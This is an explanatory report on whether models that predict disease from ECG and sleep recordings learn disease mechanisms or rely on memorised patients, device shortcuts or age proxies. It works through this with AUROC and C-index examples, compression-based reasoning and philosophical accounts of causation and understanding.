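# Whether a model that predicts disease from physiological signals has learned the biology or only correlations

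## How disease is predicted from body signals, and four things a model can learn

A physiological signal is a recording over time of a bodily process, such as the heart's electrical activity or breathing during sleep. Physicians have read heart tracings for more than a century, mainly to find problems visible in the tracing, such as an irregular rhythm. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks on the same recordings to find conditions that physicians often cannot see in them. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews models that detect a weakly pumping heart, abnormal potassium levels, anaemia and sepsis from a heart tracing, and others that estimate the risk of a rhythm disorder before it appears on any recording.

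Many of these models score well on patients outside their training data, but a good score doesn't show what the model has learned. It may be responding to the effect of a failing heart on the trace, the patient's age, or the machine that made the recording. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to use the model on its own patients, and to anyone who hopes to learn about the disease from it.

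### What the recordings measure

An electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes on the limbs and chest to record the voltages the heart produces as it beats. The standard version usually lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, each a different electrical view of the heart. Each beat leaves a small bump as the upper chambers activate, then a sharp spike called the QRS complex as the ventricles (the main pumping chambers) activate, then a rounded wave as the ventricles recover. The QRS complex normally lasts less than a tenth of a second.

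The electroencephalogram (EEG) does something similar for the brain, using electrodes on the scalp to record the summed activity of many nerve cells. A pulse-wave recording, or photoplethysmogram (PPG), uses a light sensor on the finger or wrist to track blood volume under the skin. Smartwatches collect large amounts of this data. *AnyPPG* (2025) used over 100,000 hours of PPG recordings for training. An overnight sleep study combines sensors for brain activity, eye movements, heart activity, muscle tone, airflow, and chest and belly movement. Emmanuel Mignot, a sleep researcher whom Bai (2026) interviewed for Stanford Medicine, calls it "a kind of general physiology".

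### Where the labels come from

To learn to predict a disease, a model needs labelled recordings, and the labels come from different sources. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight ECG models on 26 tasks. Some of the labels are cardiologists' statements about the ECG trace, some come from a separate test such as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and some are diagnosis codes that a hospital entered at discharge.

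Heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, shows how much this choice matters. One common form involves a low ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes how Attia and colleagues built the best-known detector. They used ECGs from 35,970 patients who had also had an echocardiogram within two weeks, and counted an ejection fraction below 35% as disease and anything else as healthy. Much of the model's apparent error came from this cutoff, since 59% of the people it wrongly flagged had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, which is still impaired.

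Diagnosis codes are a less exact measure of disease. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) grouped the codes in patients' health records into disease categories, and counted someone as a future case only if the first code appeared more than seven days after the sleep study. That rule removes the most trivial cases. But the codes reflect medical attention as well as illness, because a code marks the day a doctor recorded a disease, which may be years after it began, and people who never see a doctor don't get one.

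### One recording, from trace to score

A ten-second ECG with twelve leads, each measured 500 times a second, produces 60,000 numbers. Software first converts these numbers to a standard form, which varies by model. According to *PhysioTRACE* (2026), ECG-FM resamples every trace to 500 measurements a second, rescales it to a common average and spread, and cuts it into five-second pieces, while CREMA resamples to 250 measurements a second and keeps the full ten seconds.

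The encoder, a neural network, then turns the trace into a much shorter list of numbers, called the embedding. The sleep model SleepFM, for example, turns each five-second piece of signal into 128 numbers. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. Developers train a foundation model on a large body of mostly unlabelled recordings, then adapt it to many tasks. Its encoder learns from exercises that need no diagnosis. A typical exercise is to fill in a hidden stretch of the trace. Anything that helps with the exercise can end up in the embedding, including the hum of a particular machine.

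Last comes the task head, which turns the embedding into a prediction. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Here the z's are the numbers in the embedding, and training on labelled patients sets the weights w and the constant b. Developers may freeze the encoder and train only the head, or fine-tune both. The advantage of a pretrained encoder is that it needs fewer labelled examples. In the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues, pretrained models used 3.3 to 9 times fewer to match a network trained from scratch. The weakness, for this report's question, is that training puts weight on any number that correlates with the label in the training data, whatever the reason for the correlation.

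### AUROC and C-index

Researchers usually grade such scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose three patients with heart failure score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a patient who has heart failure with one who doesn't. The patient with heart failure scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

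AUROC depends only on how a model ranks people by risk, so a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* tested a detector of low ejection fraction on 13,960 people from four US sites. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92, but only 30.5% of the people it flagged had the condition, because only 7.9% of the group had it.

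Researchers use the C-index to measure how well a model predicts who will fall ill first. It is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the correct order of onset. Suppose patient A develops heart failure after one year and B after three, C leaves the study healthy after two years, and D is still healthy after six. A can be compared with all three others, because they were still healthy and in the study when A was diagnosed. B can be compared with D but not with C, who might have left the study and fallen ill before B did. C and D can't be compared, because neither was diagnosed. That leaves four pairs. If the model gave A a risk score of 0.7, B 0.8, C 0.3 and D 0.2, it ranked every pair correctly except A and B, so the C-index is 0.75.

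Both calculations use only the scores and outcomes, so neither depends on how the model got from the trace to the score.

### Four ways to be right about heart failure

A model can memorise which patients have a disease, but this does not help it diagnose new people. Suppose a woman with heart failure has had nine ECGs in five years. A researcher shuffles all the hospital's recordings without grouping them by patient, and seven of hers land in the training set and two in the test set. The shape of an ECG depends partly on a person's anatomy, so a network that has stored her trace together with her diagnosis will get both test recordings right. Thapa and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all of a participant's recordings in the same set.

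Suppose the emergency ward records ECGs on a portable machine with its own filter and noise, while the outpatient clinic uses a different machine. Emergency patients have heart failure more often. A network that detects the portable machine has learned a shortcut, a general rule that predicts the label through how the data were collected or how patients were treated. The rule works on new patients as long as the hospital's practices stay the same. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) cites a review of COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. Some of them used the marker that a portable X-ray machine leaves on the image, outside the lungs, because staff tend to use that machine for sicker patients. Memorised patients and shortcuts are the clear examples of a cached correlation, an association that a model stores and reuses without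 representing what produces it.

Heart failure becomes more common with age, and the ECG also changes with age. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age*, a network trained on 292,484 people without significant heart disease estimated age from the ECG with an average error of about five years, and did nearly as well on a separate set of recordings. A heart-failure model could therefore perform well by estimating age and giving older people higher risk scores. Age would then be a proxy, meaning a real bodily or personal state that goes with higher risk but is not the disease process. The heart-age result shows that a model can estimate age from the ECG (decodability), but not that any given heart-failure model uses age (reliance).

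The last possibility is the one everybody hopes for, that the model responds to a trace of the mechanism, the causal process by which the disease arises and alters the signal. For a weakened ventricle, cardiologists know several such traces. García‐Escobar, Vera‐Vera and colleagues (2022), in *Subtle QRS changes are associated with reduced ejection fraction, diastolic dysfunction*, collect the evidence:

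- **Width.** In a large US cohort, people whose QRS complex lasted more than 100 milliseconds developed heart failure at 2.64 times the rate of the others.
- **Notches.** Extra notches in the QRS complex go with scar tissue in the heart muscle. In one study they were present in 85.6% of patients with a scar, while the textbook sign, a deep Q wave, was present in 36.3%.
- **Height.** When fluid builds up in the body, the whole trace shrinks, by roughly one millivolt summed over the twelve leads for every 3.4 kg gained. It grows back as the patient loses the fluid.

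The physical cause of the widening is fairly well understood. Scarring and stretching of the ventricle damage the heart's conduction system, as *Understanding non-response to cardiac resynchronisation therapy* explains, and the impulse then has to spread slowly from cell to cell. *ISE/ISHNE expert consensus statement on the ECG diagnosis of left ventricular hypertrophy* cites supporting computer simulations, in which slowed conduction widens the QRS complex more than extra muscle does.

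None of these signs is reliable on its own. *Electrocardiographic Patterns of Depolarization Abnormalities* gives estimates that only 14% to 47% of patients with a reduced ejection fraction have a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds. A shrunken ECG trace also occurs in lung disease. A network that does much better than these signs must be combining many faint signs or using something else.

The four possibilities come apart when the test conditions change:

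| What the heart-failure score rests on | New patients, same hospital | New hospital, different machines | Comparison among people of the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered patients | Fails | Fails | Holds only for patients already stored |
| The emergency-ward machine | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Age | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Effects of the weakened ventricle | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds |

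The third column is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods not in its training data. The bottom row includes "mostly" because a real trace of disease can also be harder to detect elsewhere. One low-ejection-fraction detector that Shaulian and colleagues discuss did well overall in a European hospital population but worse in patients with a fast heartbeat, atrial fibrillation or an already wide QRS complex. So a fall in AUROC at a new hospital does not prove that the model used a shortcut, and a steady AUROC does not rule one out, since two hospitals may both send their sickest patients to the portable machine.

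### What causes what

Disease changes the body, for example by scarring tissue, stretching the ventricle or making fluid collect. Age also changes the body, and it makes disease more likely. The body produces the signal, and the recording equipment alters it. A recording's provenance is how, where and with what device it was made, and traces of this can remain after the data are cleaned. For example, a device that takes 250 measurements a second cannot capture anything that oscillates more than 125 times a second, and resampling its output to 500 measurements a second does not restore the missing detail.

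A confounder is a factor that affects both the signal (or its recording) and the disease label, so it links the two without the disease causing the signal. Age is one example. Severe breathlessness can be another, because it brings a patient to the emergency ward, where the portable machine is, and also prompts the doctor to order the scan that yields the diagnosis.

A wide QRS complex is part of the mechanism of heart failure, sometimes as an effect of the weak ventricle and sometimes as its cause. An electrical block that widens the QRS complex also makes the two sides of the ventricle contract out of step, which wastes effort. *Presence of contractile impairment appears crucial for structural remodeling* studied patients who had such a block without a known cause. In 33 of them, the ejection fraction was normal after correcting for the out-of-step movement, so the electrical fault alone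 explained the weak pumping. In another 22, the muscle itself was also impaired.

Referral also affects the data because it determines who gets recorded. The patients in Thapa and colleagues' research were mostly people a doctor had referred for a sleep study. Shaulian and colleagues warn of the same problem in ECG research that includes only patients who had both an ECG and a scan, and *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) adds that a signal found in one hospital may reflect local patients or testing practices. These differences can distort the link between signal and disease even when the equipment is identical. For example, if doctors order scans only for people who are breathless or have an abnormal ECG, everyone in the data with a normal ECG was breathless. These people have heart failure far more often than people with a normal ECG in the general population, so a model trained on them will overestimate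 the risk for anyone in that population whose ECG is normal.

### Why "biology or correlation" is too coarse

In training, all four routes are correlations with the label, so the width of the QRS complex gains weight in the task head the same way the use of a portable machine does. A proxy such as age is also biology in the ordinary sense, though it is not heart failure.

It can also be hard to separate a proxy from the disease. García‐Escobar and colleagues report that people whose age as estimated from their ECG was more than seven years above their actual age tended to have a low ejection fraction, high blood pressure or diseased coronary arteries. The "age" a network estimates may therefore partly reflect accumulated heart damage.

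A similar pattern appeared among the false alarms in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*. The model flagged 348 people whose ejection fraction turned out to be above the 40% cut-off. Only 57 of them had a completely normal scan, while the other 291 had at least one notable cardiac finding. The model seems to detect heart trouble in general more than weak ventricles in particular. But minor findings are common in older people, so this figure alone is not enough to tell whether the model is detecting heart disease or age.

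One model can also use all four routes at once. Suppose the breathless man of 70 scores 2.2, of which 0.9 comes from his wide QRS complex, 0.8 from his age and 0.5 from the emergency-ward machine, and the hospital acts on any score above 2.0. If he were recorded on the outpatient machine, he would score 1.7 and the hospital would not act, even though his heart is the same. The question of whether this model has learned biology has no yes-or-no answer, but one can ask how much of the score would remain if the machine were changed, or if he were compared with other men of 70.

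The proportions will also differ by disease. High potassium directly affects how the heart conducts and recovers, so a model can detect it from a strong trace in the signal, with little help from age. An early prostate tumour has no comparable effect on the heart's electricity, so predictions of it could depend mostly on age. Even if the two prediction heads share an encoder, good evidence about what one has learned would be weak evidence about the other.

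## Why compression rules out memorisation but not shortcuts

Training puts weight on anything that correlates with the label, but some correlations are easier to learn than others, and a network that has found a good one may gain little from the rest. Data compression is useful for predicting which correlations a network will learn. In compression, a rule is good if it lets you write the data down in fewer bits.

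Imagine two clinics that hold the same set of ECGs, and only the first knows which patients have heart failure. It wants to send the diagnoses to the second in as few bits as possible. It can send a plain list, or it can send a rule for predicting heart failure from the trace, followed by corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong. The minimum description length principle (MDL) is to choose the rule H that minimises

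L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, and L(D|H) is the number needed to send the labels D to someone who already has the rule. The second number depends on how often the rule is right. If it is right with probability p, whichever answer it gives, each label costs on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That comes to 1 bit for a rule that only guesses, 0.722 bits for a rule that is right 80% of the time, and 0.469 bits for one that is right 90% of the time.

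Suppose the clinic has 10,000 recordings, half of them from diseased patients. Listing the diagnoses directly takes 10,000 bits. A lookup table that stores the diagnosis for every recording needs no corrections, so L(D|H) is zero. But the table needs one bit per recording, so L(H) is at least 10,000 and the table saves no bits. Memorising only the exceptions to a rule doesn't help either, because listing the rule's mistakes takes about as many bits inside the rule as among the corrections. Memorising can save bits when patients have several recordings. If one woman has nine, for example, a single stored diagnosis covers all nine labels.

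### A worked example

Suppose all 10,000 recordings come from the hospital with the portable machine in its emergency ward. A biological rule, based on the width, notches and height of the QRS complex, takes 1,000 bits to describe and is right 80% of the time. The labels then take 7,219 bits, for a total of 8,219. A device rule, which predicts heart failure whenever the portable machine made the recording, takes 100 bits and is right 90% of the time. Its labels take 4,690 bits, for a total of 4,790. Both totals are smaller than the lookup table's, and the device rule's is smaller than the biological rule's by more than 3,400 bits. More recordings from the same hospital widen the gap, because the device rule needs about a quarter of a bit less for each label.

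A rule could also use both signs. If their errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy, encoding the labels takes 3,642 bits and describing the combined rule takes 1,100, for a total of 4,742. That is 48 bits fewer than with the device rule alone, so adding the biological sign improves compression slightly, but the combined rule still uses the device.

The usual remedy is more varied data. If we add 50,000 recordings from other hospitals, again half from patients with the disease, but with machine type unrelated to disease, the device rule is right for 9,000 recordings at the first hospital and 25,000 elsewhere, or 57% of the total. The number of bits it needs rises to about 59,300. The biological rule is still right 80% of the time and needs about 44,300 bits. It would have needed fewer bits than the device rule after only about 5,000 of the new recordings.

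But a combined rule is better than either. It checks whether a recording comes from the first hospital, uses the machine if so, and uses the biology otherwise. If the check takes another 100 bits, the whole rule is 1,200 bits long and the total comes to about 42,000 bits.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Total, first hospital only | Total, all 60,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | At least one per recording | 10,000 or more | 60,000 or more |
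| Biology | 1,000 | 8,219 | 44,316 |
| Device | 100 | 4,790 | 59,328 |
| Device at the first hospital, biology elsewhere | 1,200 | 5,890 | 41,986 |

More data from other hospitals can't close this last gap. Another million recordings would add about 722,000 bits to the total under either rule, leaving the two-step rule 2,330 bits ahead. The gap would widen if the other hospitals had quirks of their own. If it takes 200 bits to add a step that spots a hospital and uses its machines, a quirk as strong as the first hospital's would save that many bits after about 800 recordings.

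Making the first hospital hard to recognise would close the gap. If the check took more than about 2,430 bits to encode, the biological rule alone would be the shortest of the four. So diverse data help only up to a point if a network can identify the site from the signal, and a distinctive filter or sampling rate may be enough for that.

External validation would not expose the two-step rule, because at a new hospital the rule falls back on biology and is right 80% of the time, the same as the biological rule. It fails when the first hospital moves the portable machine to the outpatient clinic, or at a new hospital whose recordings happen to resemble the first hospital's.

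### Networks can memorise anyway

MDL ranks rules, but nothing forces a neural network to follow the ranking. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in a standard set of photographs in ten classes with a random one, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. Inception, an image network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights, reached 100% accuracy on its training images with both the true and the random labels. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing would give. On a larger set of a million images in 1,000 categories, the network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues did not retune the training for random labels, and it took only slightly longer.

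They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any set of labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 10,000 ECGs of 60,000 numbers each, that is 80,000 weights. Current models are far larger. Hypnos, the sleep model that Carter and Tarassenko (2026) present in *Next-Token Prediction Learns Generalisable Representations of Sleep Physiology*, has versions with 37 million to 222 million weights.

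These results undermined a common explanation of why networks work on new data, namely that they can only represent fairly simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if this were true, a network should have failed to fit random labels, and it didn't. Penalties on complexity don't explain much either, since Inception scored 89.05% on new images with two standard safeguards against overfitting and 85.75% with neither. If simplicity does explain the success, the training process must favour simple rules among the many that the network could represent. A disease model's perfect accuracy on its training patients therefore doesn't show what it has learned.

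*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated that language models can memorise about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. At that rate, fewer than 3,000 weights could hold all 10,000 heart-failure labels, although an ECG network may store fewer bits per weight than a language model.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) separates memorisation from generalisation using six-symbol strings that follow a grammar. Encoding each string takes 35.44 bits without any information about the grammar and 20.93 bits with a perfect model of it. If a trained model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for a string in its training data, it must have memorised something about that particular string.

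The same reasoning applies to disease labels. If the biological rule were the best possible, no model could get below 0.722 bits per label on new patients, and a model that needed only 0.3 bits on its training patients would have memorised some of them. We can calculate the best possible figure for the grammar from its rules, but nobody knows it for heart failure. The measure also can't detect shortcuts. At the first hospital, the device rule needs 0.469 bits per label for both training and new patients, so it would appear to generalise very well.

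### When storing a single case pays

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that some memorisation is necessary for good predictions. He measures how far a network has memorised example i by training it with and without that example:

memorisation = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

If a network labels a recording correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 10% of the time otherwise, the label's memorisation value is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when this value is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

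His argument depends on data having a long tail, meaning many types of case that are each rare. Suppose one of the 10,000 recordings comes from a patient with an unusual inherited heart disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, the next 10,000 patients will include about one more, and a network that stored the first case may get the second right. If the recording was a one-off, storing it gains nothing. A learner can't distinguish the two from a single example, so to catch the rare diseases it has to store the one-offs too.

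Feldman considers a case with 50,000 types, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their type. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

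This qualifies the argument from compression. Storing a one-off case takes about as many bits as it saves, so it makes no difference to the MDL count, and the benefit appears only when a similar patient turns up later. Pressure to keep a model small therefore affects rare conditions most. Feldman uses this to explain why compressing models, or training them to protect privacy, can hurt small subgroups most. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that stored rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

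It is uncertain how much of this applies to medical data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the theory but cautions that it is unclear how far it extends to more typical datasets. Even if the theory does apply, Feldman's stored label is useful because it carries over to other people with the same condition. His argument does not support a model that stores a woman's trace and recognises her next recording.

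### Shortcuts as cheap rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They classified learned rules as overfitted, shortcut or intended, depending on how far each generalises beyond the training data. In their toy example, a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and failed when the shapes moved. Tests on pictures with the original positions could not have shown whether it was using position, shape or the number of white pixels.

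Their medical example is a model that found pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then rely on how common pneumonia was there. In the worked example above, knowing only the hospital didn't help predict disease because half the patients at every hospital were diseased, but real hospitals have different disease rates. If 80% of one hospital's patients had heart failure and 20% of another's, a rule based only on the hospital would be right 80% of the time, as good as the biological rule and probably much shorter.

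Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to ease of learning. Once a network has learned a simple rule that works, the usual training objective does little to push it towards another, and they observe that adding more data rarely removes the opportunity for shortcuts. This is a general observation, and it doesn't establish when a network will switch from one rule to another.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether MDL predicts the switch. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour was also correlated with the answer, and the strength of the correlation depended on which of several sources the image came from. In some experiments, the image also had a watermark at its edge, drawn from a set specific to its source. Shape, colour and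 watermark correspond roughly to the biology, the device and the hospital's signature in the worked example.

To predict the switch, they needed L(H) for each feature, which is hard to determine from a network's weights. They scrambled every feature except one, trained a network on a small batch, and counted the bits it needed to encode the next batch. They then retrained it on larger and larger sets, counting the bits each time, until it stopped improving. The extra bits that the earlier networks needed, compared with the final one, add up to the length of the rule. By this measure, a short rule is one that a network learns from few examples. Researchers could measure the 100 and 1,000 bits of the worked example in the same way if they had ECGs in which they could scramble the device and the biology separately.

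As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more, provided that shape predicted the answer better. When watermarks were available, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell once the networks had seen enough images to learn the watermarks. A larger set of watermarks delayed the switch from shape to watermarks. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

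So more data can first stop a model from using one shortcut and then lead it to use another. But the experiment's data are much cleaner than any hospital's. The theory treats the features as separate and assumes that a learner uses one at a time, while Marty and colleagues' own networks shifted gradually and used a mixture near the switching points. In real patients, age, QRS width and the choice of machine are correlated, and each is only partly predictive, so we should expect an ECG model to use a mixture of them.

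Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining might help because a pretrained encoder has already captured much of the structure of the data, so a complicated but reliable rule takes fewer extra bits to learn. In the worked example, the biological rule might fall from 1,000 bits to 300. But pretraining also reduces the bits needed for rules that use anything else the encoder has learned. If the embedding already separates hospitals, the check for the first hospital could take almost no extra bits to learn.

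### Is understanding a kind of compression?

Some philosophers think that understanding consists of compression. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers a few main ideas and rebuilds the rest. On Wilkenfeld's account, the student doesn't understand the proof because, like the lookup table, he has stored every step without compressing it.

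The ECG itself offers the account a strong case. McSharry, Clifford and colleagues (2003), in *A Dynamical Model for Generating Synthetic Electrocardiogram Signals*, produced realistic heart tracings from three linked equations:

dx/dt = αx − ωy

dy/dt = αy + ωx

dz/dt = −Σ aᵢ Δθᵢ exp(−Δθᵢ² / 2bᵢ²) − (z − z₀)

The first two equations move a point around a circle, one lap per heartbeat. The speed is ω, and α = 1 − √(x² + y²) pulls the point back whenever it drifts off the circle. The third gives the voltage z, which gets a push up or down at five places on the circle, one for each labelled peak or dip in a heartbeat (P, Q, R, S and T). Δθᵢ is the point's angular distance from place i, aᵢ sets the strength of the push and bᵢ sets its width. The last term returns the voltage to a baseline z₀, which rises and falls with breathing.

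Fifteen numbers therefore fix the shape of the beat, whereas a ten-second recording of a single lead contains 5,000. In real hearts, the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the recovery wave increases linearly as the heartbeat slows. The model reproduces this relationship, although its designers did not put it in, because a slower lap stretches the time between the waves. Producing a further true fact from a short description is what Wilkenfeld means by understanding.

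But the equations compress the ECG trace, and the model contains no cells, muscle or scar tissue. McSharry and colleagues chose the positions of the waves by looking at a normal person's ECG, and they call their approach "data-driven". To imitate a disease, the operator moves or reshapes a wave by hand, so the equations can produce a wide QRS complex but don't explain why a weak ventricle should have one. Similarly, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that a network predicted the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravity.

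Carter and Tarassenko cite these equations as evidence that body signals are highly compressible, and they trained Hypnos on that basis. One night of sleep recorded on eight channels gives about 30 million numbers. Carter and Tarassenko first converted each second of signal into a few symbols from a learned code, then trained the network to predict the next symbols. The training penalty is in effect the number of bits needed to encode the symbols, so the network learns by compressing. In their own comparison, Hypnos beat a retrained version of SleepFM at identifying sleep stages, with an AUROC of 0.973 against 0.952, and at detecting pauses in breathing, with 0.795 against 0.777. Compression evidently picks up a lot of physiology, but the network can also lower its penalty by learning anything else predictable in the recording, including the machine's hum.

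The worked example is a harder test for Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding. At the first hospital, the device rule is accurate, very short and right more often than the biological rule. His definition therefore seems to imply that someone who knows only the device rule understands the hospital's heart-failure cases better than someone who knows what heart failure does to the QRS complex.

He accepts a conclusion of this kind in a footnote about fitting a curve to 22 points. He says that an over-complicated curve that follows the points closely gives more understanding of "these data and no other", while the simpler true curve gives more understanding of their place in the wider world. In the hospital example, recordings from elsewhere do favour the biological rule over the device rule, which describes only one hospital's records. But the two-step rule does better than the biological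 rule on the full set of 60,000 recordings, so the wider data don't favour the biology alone. Someone who knows the two-step rule does know more, but the extra knowledge is about where the first hospital keeps its portable machine.

Wilkenfeld could answer that context determines which information is useful, and that a cardiologist has no use for facts about machines. That gives the right result, but it is the cardiologist's interest, not the length of the rule, that separates the heart from the machine. His account is also about understanding in people, so applying it to a network is already a stretch. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper on the same idea, adds that what a person understands is structured as a graph of linked parts. That might keep facts about machines apart from facts about hearts, but something other than compression would still have to identify which part is which.

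Wilkenfeld holds that understanding doesn't always require knowing causes, since mathematics has none. But he grants that if someone asks why an event happened and means what caused it, only causal information can answer the question. Whether a score reflects a failing ventricle is a causal question. Compression can help to answer it if the data come from the right experiment. Suppose the first hospital assigned its machines by coin toss for a year, and researchers trained a model only on that year's recordings. The choice of machine would then be unrelated to disease, and the biological rule would be shorter than the device rule or any mixture of the two. A patient's age would still predict heart failure, though, because no hospital can assign age at random.

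## What counts as learning the law behind the data

One way to judge whether a model has learned a cause is to check whether its predictions stay correct after someone intervenes. For example, if a hospital assigned its ECG machines by coin toss, a wide QRS complex would still predict heart failure, but the use of a portable machine no longer would. Philosophers have also proposed that the model's internal structure should match the parts of the biological mechanism, and that outside evidence should connect its output with the disease. A model can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

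### Right answers after an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward defines causes through interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, provided the change could affect Y only through X. On this view, explaining an event means showing what would have happened if things had been different.

In the worked example about compression, 90% of the patients on the first hospital's portable machine had heart failure, compared with half of all its patients. In symbols:

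P(heart failure | portable machine) = 0.9

P(heart failure | do(portable machine)) = 0.5

The "do" means someone chose the machine without regard to the patient's condition. The device rule relies on the first number, so it becomes useless once the second applies.

An ECG trace is mostly an effect of heart failure, so a model does not have to treat it as the cause. But the model's score should change when the heart changes and stay the same when only something else does. This can be tested in patients with an electrical block who get a pacemaker that makes the two sides of the ventricle contract together. The pacemaker reshapes the QRS complex even in the patients whose ventricle doesn't pump better afterward. A score based only on the shape of the QRS complex would therefore change whether or not pumping improved, while a score that tracks pumping would change only for the patients who improve.

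The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, describes a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die but failed under intervention. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, and their risk was low because of how hospitals already treated them. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to treat would change the treatment that made the score accurate.

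### Parts that match the parts of the heart

Carl Craver and other philosophers of biology hold that explaining how a heart fails means identifying the parts involved, what each one does and how they are organised. Under Craver's test, a part belongs to a mechanism if both interfering with the part changes what the mechanism does and activating the mechanism changes the part.

A heart-failure network would meet this standard if it contained quantities that represented, say, the speed of the electrical impulse, the amount of scar and the size of the ventricle, and if these affected one another as they do in the body. Reducing the quantity for impulse speed should then widen the QRS complex the network predicts. The network would not meet the standard just because the amount of scar could be decoded from its embedding.

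The equations of McSharry and colleagues fail Craver's standard because they have no terms that represent muscle or scar. A model could also fail it while giving the correct result for every intervention anyone has tried, if it stored those results without representing such parts. Craver's standard is therefore stricter in practice than Woodward's, and a model might be useful in a clinic without meeting it.

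### Evidence from outside the model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from a network even when they cannot follow how it works. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

Her first example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard. Schelling placed two types of coin on the board and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own type among its neighbours, and the board ended up segregated. This showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but researchers found some limited evidence that they do so in real cities only years later. Studying how a computer carries out the moves would not have provided that evidence.

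Sullivan then compares networks that are about equally opaque. One detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is associated with cancer, so the link is strong. At the other extreme, a network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. It relied partly on grooming and on how people posed, so its accuracy did not support its designers' theory about hormones before birth.

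Deep Patient falls between them. It learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 conditions, but did poorly on diabetes without complications. Its designers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about who has the disease. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She concludes that researchers can use it to find possible explanations of disease, which they would then have to confirm with trials or long-term studies.

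By this standard, a detector of low ejection fraction is closer to the melanoma network, because cardiologists know several ways in which a weak ventricle alters the trace. A sleep model that predicts dozens of diseases is closer to Deep Patient. But evidence that heart failure widens the QRS complex doesn't show that a particular network uses the width. Researchers have to examine the network or test it on altered recordings to find out. It is therefore hard to reduce link uncertainty without learning more about how the model works.

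In her 2022 chapter replying to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan grants that it matters which features a model relies on, and that the programming language usually doesn't matter. But she still thinks the problem is largely one of finding external evidence. Tamir and Shech had distinguished the worry that a model has no empirical connection to its target from the worry that the model or its data misrepresent the target. This distinction is useful in the asthma case, where the connection between asthma and survival was real but described patients under existing treatment, while doctors wanted to know how to plan treatment.

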